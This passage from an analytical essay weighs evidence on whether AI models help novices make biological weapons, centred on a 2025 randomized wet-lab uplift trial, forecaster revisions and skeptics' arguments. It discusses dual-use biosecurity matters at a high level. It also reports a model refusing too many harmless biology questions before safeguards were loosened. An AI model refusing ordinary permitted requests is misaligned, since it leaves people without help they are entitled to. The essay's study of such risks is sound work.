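If null results could really lower a developer's estimate, we might expect the developer to state in its policy which results would allow it to relax its biological safeguards. Anthropic's current policy lists no such results in its entries on the two biological thresholds, and for CB-1 the company promises that its protections will stay "equally or more robust" over time. Anthropic also wrote that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. That is candid, and perhaps unavoidable while the tests keep becoming too easy, but it means nobody outside the company can say in advance what would make Anthropic reverse a decision.

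OpenAI's framework makes relaxing safeguards conditional on what its rivals do. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if another company had already released a similar one. That may be sensible, since holding back a model does less good when people can get the same help elsewhere. But a study of novices has no bearing on whether the condition is met.

Developers have loosened some restrictions anyway. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Claude Fable 5 blocks by about 85 percent (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It made the change because the model was refusing too many harmless questions, and it continued to bar dual-use work such as virology. GPT-Rosalind-6 answers more questions because OpenAI vets its users. Neither company said that it had become less worried about novices.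 A company can decide that a filter is blocking the wrong people without lowering its estimate of the danger.

Other gaps in safeguards were failures to apply a policy rather than decisions about risk. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, described Anthropic's finding that its biological weapons filters had not covered the contractor chats for 11 months. This lapse shouldn't count as evidence that Anthropic thought the filters unnecessary.

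### Counting the conditions

Of the statements covered so far, six describe something that would raise the speaker's estimate of the danger, and only two describe something that would lower it. The six are Righetti's pair of thresholds, the capabilities in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2, and OpenAI's High and Critical levels.

This count leaves out the cut-off scores for individual tests, such as Anthropic's long virology tasks. Results measured against these cut-offs often count as evidence for or against risk, but a low score reassures people only about the model tested, and the trend argument is about later models.

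One of the two statements about what would lower an estimate is OpenAI's remark that laboratory studies "may ultimately change" its High classification. The remark is vague, and it also concerns a current model.

The other condition does apply to future models. Anthropic said it would be less worried if hands-on skill were enough of a barrier "to thwart the efforts of any novice in a lab". Taken literally, this condition is almost impossible to meet, because one successful novice would mean it wasn't met. In the 2025 trial, between 5 and 7 percent of each group completed the core tasks, including the group that had only the internet. The trial therefore didn't meet the one condition Anthropic had published for worrying less, even though most novices failed and AI made no significant difference.

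Anthropic probably didn't mean the phrase so strictly. A usable version would specify what share of novices must fail, on which tasks, and how capable a model they have. Righetti's ten percentage points show that such specificity is possible, and Anthropic could have chosen a figure before the trial results came out.

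## The 2025 laboratory trial: forecasts before it and revisions after it

Before they knew the results of the 2025 trial, seventy-seven people forecast how many novices would succeed with and without AI, and estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic. Most of them answered again after learning the results, so we can check whether, and how much, the null result changed their minds.

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do in biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025.

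### What the novices did

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 participants who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. The team randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and the team added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out in August. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

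Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, without a protocol or instructions on which materials to use. After a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid, they had three core tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations, joining pieces of DNA (cloning), and getting cells to produce a harmless virus that can't copy itself. The last task was to measure genetic material. The core tasks represent the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and the team simplified the cloning, so it tested only some of the skills an attacker would need.

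Before the trial began, the team chose as its main measure whether a participant completed all three core tasks. The staff who scored the samples didn't know which group each came from. The team registered its analysis plan before it learned who was in which group, so it couldn't choose the measure that gave the most striking result.

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. A one-sided test of whether the models helped gave a P value of 0.759, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76 percent of the time. Active Site's summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, also gives the results for each task.

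| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Cell culture was the only task on which the models came close to a statistically reliable effect (P = 0.059). Novices with AI also finished it about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 percent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5 percent of those without. That difference is statistically reliable, but it is weaker evidence because the comparison excludes people who dropped out, and the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable.

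When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with AI was ahead on 21 of them. After the trial, they also combined the data from all five tasks in a single statistical model, because so few people had completed the core tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95 percent range 0.74 to 2.62), and on the three core tasks together by 1.32. They put the probability that AI helps at all on a typical task at about 85 percent.

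"AI made no significant difference" and "AI probably helped a little" are both fair descriptions of the trial. The second has weaker support because it relies on an analysis the team chose afterwards, while the first relies on the measure it chose beforehand. Even taken at face value, the later analysis implies a modest benefit: multiplying the internet-only success rate of 6.6 percent by 1.32 would raise it to about 9 percent.

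### What the trial could have detected

The team had expected much easier tasks. It assumed that 18.8 percent of novices would succeed without AI and 40.4 percent with it. With 75 people per group, the trial would have had a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference. But only 6.6 percent succeeded without AI. At that rate, by the usual approximation, the trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting a benefit only if about 20 percent succeeded with AI. Under the stricter and more common two-sided test, the figure is about 22 percent, more than three times the internet-only rate.

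The chance of detecting smaller effects was lower. Hong and colleagues calculated a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success (about 17 percent of novices succeeding) and a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling (about 12 percent).

Given these figures, someone who thought it equally likely that the models raised the success rate to 20 percent or had no effect should now put the probability of the increase at 17 percent. If the increase they had considered was to only 12 percent, their estimate should fall from 50 to 40 percent. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn large numbers of novices into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks, but weak evidence against a doubling of the success rate.

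A doubling could matter if very many people have access to a model. Luca Righetti's threshold for graduates was a gain of ten percentage points. The trial's tasks were different and its participants mostly hadn't graduated, so the comparison is loose. Even at the top of the range for the core tasks, a multiple of 2.35, about 15.5 percent of novices would succeed, a gain of nine points, which is slightly below his threshold.

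### What the forecasters expected

In August 2025, the month the trial ended, Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the survey that followed. The institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) what share of each trial group would complete the core tasks.

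| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. Most forecasters overestimated the novices, but they overestimated the help from AI models by much more. If 12 percent of novices could succeed with the internet alone, five or fewer out of 76 would succeed about one time in eleven, so that result is unremarkable. If 27 percent could succeed with AI, four or fewer out of 77 would succeed about one time in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16 percent, that would happen only about one time in 280.

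Each forecaster gave a range as well as a single figure, so many had allowed for a result lower than their best guess. Their forecast was still a risky prediction in Popper's sense, and it failed. Active Site, which designed the trial, was even further off, with a planning assumption of 40.4 percent success with AI, more than double the rate it expected without AI.

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the results, although they know the work best. They expected nearly a third of novices to succeed without any AI. But they also expected the smallest proportional benefit from AI, a multiple of about 1.3, which matches the estimate from the combined data. With only 17 virologists, the match may be luck. Still, a forecaster can be badly wrong about how hard the tasks are and roughly right about how much a model helps.

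### How they revised their estimates

Before the results came out, the institute also asked forecasters for the probability that in 2028 a human-caused outbreak would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3 percent, but a quarter of forecasters gave 0.005 percent or less and another quarter gave 1 percent or more.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Parry and colleagues write in their summary that most forecasters revised their estimates down slightly, but only 40 percent did. Among the 15 people whose forecasts of the trial had been most accurate, the median fell from 0.18 to 0.10 percent.

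There are good reasons not to revise this estimate, though some of the 30 people who left theirs unchanged may deserve a skeptic's criticism that they don't count null results. The institute's definition of a human-caused outbreak includes accidents, such as laboratory leaks, which have little to do with novices using chatbots. Someone who thought nearly all the risk came from accidents or states would have no reason to revise the estimate, and neither would someone who had predicted the trial's result.

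It is harder to explain by the trial alone why nine people raised their estimates. The institute had also shown everyone the other respondents' forecasts, and a person who gave 0.005 percent might well raise their estimate after seeing that the typical answer was 60 times higher. For the same reason, we can't attribute all of the fall in the median to the trial.

The forecasters also estimated the outbreak risk for a hypothetical 2026 repeat of the trial with newer models. If 5 percent of novices succeeded with AI, the median forecaster would put the risk at 0.3 percent. If 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, a fivefold effect, the estimate would be 0.7 percent. If half succeeded with AI, it would be 1.3 percent. All groups of forecasters gave higher estimates for higher success rates, so they considered trials of this kind to be evidence about the risk.

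These answers provide a rough check on the forecasters' actual revision. Between the first two outcomes, each extra percentage point of novice success adds about 0.02 percentage points of risk. The 2025 result was 22 points below the median forecast. At the same rate, the risk estimate should have fallen by more than 0.4 points, which is impossible because it started at 0.3. It actually fell by 0.1 points. Medians of different people's answers don't have to fit together the way one person's beliefs do, and a 2026 trial would be better evidence about 2028 than a 2025 trial is. Even so, the forecasters seem to have been readier to raise their estimates after a future positive result than to lower them after the actual null result.

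The forecasters' predictions about later models changed more clearly. Before they knew the results, the institute had asked them to predict repeats of the trial in later years, and most lowered those predictions once they knew the results. The median forecast for the group with AI is now 7 percent in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in a 2030 repeat. The forecasters treated a null result about one generation of models as evidence about the next, which never happens according to the moving-goalposts objection.

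*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the institute's earlier survey, found that the typical expert expected epidemic risk to rise fivefold if models gained several capabilities, including the skill at virology troubleshooting that o3 seems to have reached in 2025. In the trial, novices with o3 did no better at the core tasks than the people without it. Experts had underestimated how soon models would reach high benchmark scores and overestimated how soon they would help in the laboratory. They had assumed too strong a link between benchmark scores and laboratory benefits, so a fivefold rise in risk is hard to justify from the benchmark result alone.

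### A result about mid-2025 models

Active Site called its result a "snapshot" of AI capabilities in mid-2025 and said that researchers should repeat the trial as models and users improve. The survey had asked about later repeats from the start, so this request was on record before the result, though a skeptic will recognise it as the familiar one to wait for the next model. Active Site had also committed itself to a measure that could produce an embarrassing result, and it reported that result.

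But a proponent who sets the trial aside by calling it a "snapshot" has made no prediction about later results, whereas the forecasters who used the same idea gave numbers for 2026 and 2030.

### Whether the novices used the models well

Righetti, a senior author of the trial, discussed its lessons in a piece for METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. He thought the result suggested that the current risk was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. He also warned that a trial might understate how much a model can help people in real life, because participants may be slow to learn how to use it and other developers can take months to build useful tools on top of it. He said that trials might also overstate the effect, and that researchers don't yet know which is true.

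The team had anticipated that people might use the AI models poorly, so it gave everyone four hours of training. But it still planned the trial on the assumption that the models would double the success rate. Nobody had expected poor use to cancel the benefit, and it became a leading explanation only after the result.

The trial's data give this explanation mixed support. Forty percent of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph, though models can often diagnose a problem from one. But people who used the models more, or who uploaded more pictures, were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that the models were helping, while people in the internet-only group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. If novices had mainly needed time to learn, we might expect eight weeks of practice to have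 made the models more useful to them. These comparisons are only suggestive, since the researchers didn't decide who used the models heavily, and struggling participants may have asked the most questions. Giving novices more training and rerunning the trial with the same models would be a better test.

Righetti thought the 2025 baseline would help people judge what it meant if a later trial found a larger uplift, "say, 15 percentage points". That would raise the internet-only rate of 6.6 percent to almost 22 percent, an increase about as small as a trial of this size can reliably detect. He gave the figure as an example, not a threshold, and didn't name a later result that would be reassuring.

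### Whether experts were the people to test

Another response was that the trial had tested the wrong people. Some people who worry about AI biological risk argued that experts will benefit from better models first, because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. Experts might therefore have dangerous help for years before a trial shows that novices benefit. They added that past attackers often had scientific training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI concluded that a US Army researcher had sent the 2001 anthrax letters.

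Others answered that novices are far more numerous. If one person in a million would attempt mass murder with a biological weapon if they could, that would be 300 people among 300 million Americans and 0.2 among 200,000 people with doctorates in biology. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely as a novice to succeed for the two groups to be equally dangerous. That's possible, because almost no novice could complete the whole process unaided, but the difference in numbers explains why developers wrote thresholds about novices.

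The concern about experts predates the trial. OpenAI tested experts alongside students in 2024, and Righetti's earlier risk estimate treated biologists with doctorates separately. Shifting the concern to experts is unfair only when someone who had warned about novices does so after the novices fail and remains just as alarmed. The trial provides little evidence about the danger from experts, but it should lower that person's estimate of the danger from novices, and therefore of the total danger.

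If the argument is correct and experts benefit before novices do, a hands-on trial with experts should already find a clear benefit. A well-run trial that found none would count heavily against the argument. No hands-on trial with experts has appeared. Experts are harder to recruit than novices and differ more from one another, and success at original research is harder to define than success at a standard task. According to MATS's *Active Site*, a page for applicants to a research fellowship programme, Active Site is considering work on expert uplift.

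### Whether the models gave bad advice

The most detailed explanation came in November 2026, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). It describes how SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models, concentrating on the cloning task, the only one on which the group with AI did worse. Before doing any cloning in the laboratory, participants had to work out at a computer which materials to combine and how.

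The models had handled this less well than the original records suggested. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, 56 requested the right ones but only 12 finished the task, so a lack of hands-on skill seemed to have stopped the other 44. However, many people had requested several materials, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. The reviewers checked the laboratory notebooks and found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong materials in their last attempt and another four had used the wrong method, which left 29 with a plan that could have worked.

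Twelve successes out of 29 is 41 percent, about double the 21 percent that the original records implied. Rodriguez and colleagues call 41 percent an upper bound, because some of the people with bad plans would have failed in the laboratory even with good ones. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in general.

The reanalysis explains why the models gave no advantage on this task, but not why the task was so hard. More than 80 percent of the internet-only group failed it, even though they had no model to give them bad advice. Of the 29 people who had a workable plan, 17 still didn't succeed in the laboratory.

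Suppose a newer model had given all 60 people a workable plan, and 41 percent of them had then succeeded. That would be about 25 people, or 32 percent of the group, instead of 16 percent. If the success rate for the three core tasks also doubled, it would rise from 5.2 to about 10 percent. Even under that generous assumption, a repeat trial of the same size would have at best about a one-in-five chance of detecting the improvement in its main measure. The next trial could therefore easily produce another null result even if the reviewers are right. A prediction about the cloning task would be a better test of their explanation, because the same trial would have roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting the difference there.

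Hong and colleagues had already reported in February 2026 that the models often recommended the wrong materials. Both teams reached the explanation after seeing the null result. Nine days before the reanalysis came out, SecureBio published *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), which argues that inexperience in the laboratory is weak protection. The new findings therefore supported a position the organisation had already taken publicly.

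The reviewers also reported that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope much better with badly written questions. If newer models had repeated the old mistakes, that would have counted against the reviewers' explanation of the failure. In Lakatos's terms, the revised theory led to a new finding, whereas merely saying that the next model will do better does not.

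The finding is biased toward newer models, though. If researchers begin with a list of mistakes that old models made, they will miss any new kinds of mistake, so newer models will tend to look better. The finding also concerns only the advice. The trial was supposed to test whether novices who get good advice do better at the bench, and the reanalysis can't show whether they do with 2026 models.

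Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that future studies with more advanced models "could find greater uplift". No result would contradict that claim, because it only says what could happen. A testable prediction would be that, in a large repeat trial, novices with a 2026 model will complete the cloning task more often than novices with only the internet.

### Whether hands-on skill was the barrier

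Skeptics can explain the result more simply by saying that the novices were not held back by a lack of knowledge. Models answered biology questions better than most virologists, yet novices who had those models gained no significant advantage in the laboratory. Peppin and colleagues made a similar argument in 2024, so skeptics can more plausibly claim to have stated their explanation beforehand than proponents can for any of theirs.

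Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that novices needed to watch somebody do the work. Hong and colleagues concluded that strong scores on knowledge tests may overstate how much models help in a physical laboratory.

Other details don't fit so well. Researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55 percent of the internet-only novices succeeded at it. It was also the task on which AI seemed to help most. On the cloning task, 31 of the 60 people with AI who attempted it failed to work out a usable plan, which takes information rather than manual skill. Lack of the right information was therefore at least one of the things that stopped them, and better models may be able to remove that obstacle.

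A skeptic can therefore claim that the result agreed with their prediction, but only partly for the reason they gave. If hands-on skill is the main barrier, as they argue, models that give better advice should still add little to novices' success rates in the next trial. A repeat in which 20 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 6 or 7 percent without it would be strong evidence against their view. If skeptics explained such a result by a change in the participants or the tasks, they would be moving the goalposts themselves.

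The trial also can't show that AI gives novices no help, as some skeptics may want it to. Its data are compatible with AI more than doubling a novice's chance of success on a typical task.

### No repeat yet

Active Site says it is committed to repeating the trial, but nobody has published a repeat with 2026 models. Righetti proposed running trials about twice a year, independently of any company's release schedule, because developers have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Companies launched four new leading models while the novices in the 2025 trial were still working. That trial cost $1.9 million, compared with about $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a widely used set of biology questions. He thought staffing was a bigger obstacle than money, since a team of four had spent more than a year on the trial.

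A repeat of the trial could test the forecasters' numbers for 2026, though mostly by showing that they were too low. If 7 percent of novices would succeed with 2026 models, as they forecast, a trial of the same size would almost certainly find no significant benefit, so that result should hardly change their minds. Ten or more successes among 77 people with AI would be a surprise, since that would happen only about one time in 24 at a true rate of 7 percent.

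The forecast for 2030 is even harder to check with a trial this small. Detecting a rise from 6.6 to 11 percent with the usual 80 percent power would take about 650 people in each group, more than eight times as many as in the 2025 trial.

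## What evidence the skeptics would accept

If a repeat of the 2025 trial found a large benefit for novices, skeptics would have to accept the result or explain it away. Since 2023 they have given three main reasons for doubt: models offer nothing beyond what a search engine does, models can't supply hands-on skill, and attackers lack materials, equipment or motive. A skeptic who gave each reason only after a test had undermined the previous one would also be moving the goalposts.

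Skeptics as a group mostly haven't moved the goalposts, since all three reasons appeared in late 2023, in *Propaganda or Science* or the comments under it. 1a3orn's principle of substitution covered search engines, and the blocker principle allowed for the other two. A commenter with a molecular biology degree thought most of the barriers were practical, and another pointed out that people hardly ever attempt such attacks. But anyone who relied on only one of these reasons has to concede something when a test contradicts it.

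### Whether models add anything to a search engine

This reason is the easiest to test, because it needs only a control group with internet access. RAND and OpenAI ran such tests on 2023 models and found no reliable advantage. Before RAND's results came out, a commenter asked 1a3orn about the design, and someone, apparently 1a3orn, replied with the objection that the teams couldn't use printed books. Developers probably train models on textbooks, so the teams with a model had a substitute for textbooks that the other teams lacked. A skeptic could fairly have used this objection to discount a positive result, because it was raised before the results came out. The objection also makes the null result slightly more convincing, because the lack of books favoured the teams with a model.

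Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ran a larger test on newer models, using tasks done entirely on a computer. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Forty-seven had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long task, either with or without models. The other ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered hard biology questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models.

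Participants with access to AI models could consult several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. The others could use the web without AI summaries. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The table shows some of the average scores.

| Test | Internet only | With models | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
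| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| One ABC-Bench coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | no figure |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | no figure |

Novices with models did better than the internet-only group on seven of the eight benchmarks, and better than experts on three of the four that had expert scores. Zhang and colleagues report that the overall odds of a correct answer rose 4.16-fold, with a 95 percent range of 2.63 to 6.87. Novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, or about 3.4 times as many correct answers.

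This result contradicts the claim that a model adds nothing to a search engine, at least for answering difficult questions. Jasper Götting, a SecureBio researcher, told Transformer that there is a stark difference between typing a question to get a synthesised answer and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself." The results in the table are roughly what he would predict.

This evidence has weaknesses, though. The question benchmark results come from only ten people, although each answered many questions. Models working alone also often beat the novices who were using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the models scored 49.2 percent alone and the novices using them scored 25.3 percent. A model's own score can therefore greatly overstate how well a beginner will do with it, even on questions that involve no laboratory work.

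The exception, Long-Form Virology, is hard for either side to use as evidence. Zhang and colleagues gave participants the key published paper for the task, and they suspect that this left the models little to add. If so, the result fits the skeptics' view that a model helps less once someone has the right document. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. They proposed their explanation after seeing the result, and they could test it by repeating the task without giving participants the paper.

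The blog post *Novice Uplift?*, drafted with AI help, soon objected that 17 percent is still a low score, that nobody did any laboratory work, and that only Long-Form Virology tested anything that could be misused. The objection about laboratory work is sound, and skeptics had made it long before. The others are weaker. Experts scored only 22.2 percent on the virology test, so a low score there doesn't mean incompetence, and a test about dangerous human pathogens does cover knowledge that could be misused. The post also credited the gains more to generous time limits than to better models. RAND's participants had up to 80 hours each and their models still gave no benefit, so time can't be the whole explanation.

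### Whether hands-on skill is the barrier

Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may be lowering the barrier of "tacit technical knowledge", or skill that people find hard to put into words. A study done on computers can't show that this barrier has fallen. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question how their findings carry over to a physical laboratory.

Skeptics treat laboratory skill as the central point. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn laboratory skills from hands-on mentors, and that these skills include muscle memory and sense memory, which nobody acquires by reading. The 2025 trial tested part of this claim and found no significant benefit from AI, which favoured the skeptics.

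In SecureBio's October 2026 essay, Jia and colleagues answer that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner needs days with supervision, or weeks without it, to learn manual techniques such as measuring liquids. Learning to follow a procedure in order and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They concede that this last kind of expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but their main claim is that the simplest routes to harm don't require it.

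As evidence, they cite the roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American universities awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students a year who enter iGEM, a competition in engineering living systems. But these students have teachers, equipment and teammates, so the numbers show that many people can learn the skills when taught, which is close to Olvera's point.

The 2025 trial is a better check because its novices worked alone. They had at most 156 hours in the laboratory, about four full-time weeks. In that time, more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, but few completed all three core tasks. Jia and colleagues are right that some skills once thought to need a mentor can be learned quickly, but the trial gives less support to the idea that most beginners can combine them within weeks.

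If people can easily learn laboratory skills from videos and practice, as Jia and colleagues argue, the danger from novices is greater than skeptics think, but that danger exists without AI, and models have less to add to it. They leave the effect of AI to a later essay.

The best answer to the objection comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, though she wasn't replying to it. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she argues that much tacit knowledge belongs to teams and organisations rather than individuals, and disappears when a team breaks up. Her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon whose designers, in Russia, sent detailed instructions and samples to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The staff there could not produce the weapon until some of the designers came to work beside them, and adapting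 the process to the site took three more years.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that a non-expert can't tell when a model's advice is wrong. This fits the 2025 trial, in which novices followed bad advice. Better models could remove that problem, but she holds that even perfect instructions don't give anyone the skill to carry them out or adjust them to a different laboratory.

The two sides are partly describing different projects. A state that wants an arsenal needs factories and large organisations, while SecureBio's essay is about what one untrained person could do. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history is strong evidence about states but weaker evidence about individuals. The 2025 trial can't settle the dispute because it gave novices a fully equipped laboratory, so it didn't test adapting to a different place, which she thinks is hard.

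### Materials, equipment and intent

No AI trial has tested whether attackers can get what they need, since the trials either supply the equipment or don't use any. In 2023, a_g, the influenza paper's co-author, argued that amateur biology laboratories show that equipment is less of an obstacle than people assume. The argument rests on examples, and skeptics can answer that hobbyists don't have to hide their work.

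Intent is harder still to study. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the first question to ask about terrorism is "why there is so little of it." Most people don't want to do it, and those who do rarely have deep biological expertise. A laboratory trial can't measure how many people want to commit terrorism. Their lack of expertise is less reassuring, because a model that supplied it would weaken that protection.

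The small number of past attacks doesn't show whether technical difficulty or lack of intent matters more. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, made this point in a New York Times analysis that the Greek news site Enikos summarised in September 2026. Nobody knows how many plots failed, how many the authorities stopped, or how many people gave up because the work was too difficult. Better technical help could matter a great deal if many gave up for that reason, but much less if hardly anyone ever tried.

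Anthropic's September 2026 report on the scientists it had blocked is only weak evidence of intent. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases, and according to War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, the users had hidden which countries they were in. Hiding this is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that anyone wanted a weapon.

### The skeptics' defence

Many skeptics can truthfully say that their claim was always about completed work in the real world, so benchmark scores never met their standard. Peppin and colleagues, who had faulted studies for testing only access to information, don't have to retract anything because of Zhang and colleagues' results. Someone who said that chatbots merely repeat what Google can find does have to retract that claim.

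The defence still doesn't justify ignoring the result. Suppose a skeptic believes that an untrained attacker faces three barriers and gives future models a one-in-ten chance of removing each. If the barriers are independent, the chance that models remove all three is one in a thousand. A study showing that one barrier is gone raises this to one in a hundred. The skeptic can still think the danger unlikely, but should now think it ten times as likely as before. If a model good enough to remove one barrier is also more likely to remove the others, the estimate should rise further. Conservation of expected evidence applies to the skeptic here just as it applies to proponents after a null result.

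If a skeptic would accept only a trial in which novices complete a weapon, no permissible study could count against the skeptic's claim. Proponents who warn about "a future model" without giving a date have the same problem. Skeptics can avoid it by naming a substitute they would accept, such as a hands-on trial with harmless organisms, and saying how much AI would have to help the participants to change their minds.

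### The bet

In 2023, a_g proposed a bet on models having "~zero impact" on biology research within three to ten years, and asked anyone who declined it what makes weapons research different.

The first three years ended in late 2026, and a bet on no effect already looks bad. The Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI and its partners used about 2,000 AI agents to analyse data from roughly 8 million mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. Anthropic said in August that Claude Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. These are the companies' own claims, but they would have to be almost entirely unfounded for there to be no effect.

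A skeptic could still decline the bet in 2023 without contradiction, because both sides expected models to have some effect on biology research. Seeing such an effect would therefore hardly favour either side (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). In an apparent reply in *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn granted some general speedup, but expected no big breakthroughs from language models and more from models built for biology.

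a_g's follow-up question does deserve an answer, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley supplies one. Secret weapons programmes usually start with little relevant expertise, and the need to avoid detection leads them to organise their work in ways that hinder learning. A drug company can hire experts, share problems openly and repeat an experiment until it works. A model might therefore help the company far more than a secret group. This is a reasonable hypothesis, though she draws it from past programmes that had no AI models to ask. A bet on whether novices with models will beat an internet-only group in the next laboratory trial would divide the two sides better than a_g's did.

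### What today's skeptics say, and what would change their minds

Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, is among the most prominent current skeptics. In the analysis that Enikos summarised, he judged the net effect of models such as Claude on biosecurity risk to be relatively limited so far, but thought this could change as developers improve models built specifically for biological research. In the same article, Inglesby argued that a chatbot offers a malicious user much more than a web search does, because it answers endless follow-up questions and helps fix problems.

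Endy's "relatively limited" has the same defect as Dario Amodei's "substantial risk", since neither man gave a number. Skeptics did not retreat to his concern about specialised models after chatbots improved. A commenter under *Propaganda or Science* argued in 2023 that a catastrophic attack would probably require a new virus, so the real risk would come from biological design tools. Such tools have since advanced. Enikos reports that Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, generated hundreds of thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect only *E. coli* bacteria, and that 16 of them produced working viruses. Endy did not say which result from such a model would raise his estimate.

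MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) notes that quite a few other scientists consider existing safeguards sufficient. A failure of those safeguards would refute this view, but a trial that found uplift wouldn't, because someone who holds it can also believe that unprotected models would help novices greatly.

Few skeptics have named a result that would change their minds. 1a3orn's principles describe the kind of evidence required but not how much. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants researchers to observe scientists using AI in real experiments and record what it can and can't do, which is a method rather than a result. The clearest commitment comes from a commenter under *Propaganda or Science* who supports open-source AI. The commenter called "AI isn't useful for making bioweapons" a losing argument, because AI is becoming useful for nearly everything, and promised to reconsider if AI proved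 relatively more useful for weapons than for things in general.

That condition is testable, but it is an odd threshold, because a model that doubled everyone's abilities, including attackers', would pass the commenter's test and could still be very dangerous. Another commenter replied that a better test would be whether models help attackers more than defenders. Neither the 2025 laboratory trial nor Zhang and colleagues' study was designed to make either comparison.

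The most dismissive position is one of the easiest to test. War on the Rocks describes it as the view that designing viruses is so hard that AI will add nothing beyond what the best humans can do, and names the biologists Claus Wilke and David Bellamy among those it considers dismissive. This is a critic's summary, and either of them might put it more cautiously. If the view is right, models should keep falling short of top specialists on design tasks. OpenAI's results fit that so far, since GPT-6 Astra crossed none of the company's thresholds for biological design. A model that clearly beat those specialists, with the designs confirmed in a laboratory on harmless proteins, would disprove the view.

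## A fair rule for updating

To avoid explaining away an unwelcome result, either side can write down before a trial how each possible result would change its estimate. Preregistration and adversarial collaboration, both used in other scientific fields, help with this.

### Two practices from other sciences

In preregistration, researchers fix a study's measures and analysis before they see the data. Hong and colleagues preregistered the 2025 laboratory trial but still changed some details. After the laboratory work ended, for example, they lowered the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure, because of limits on the materials they had supplied. They made this change before learning which group it would help, and they reported it, so readers have little reason to suspect it.

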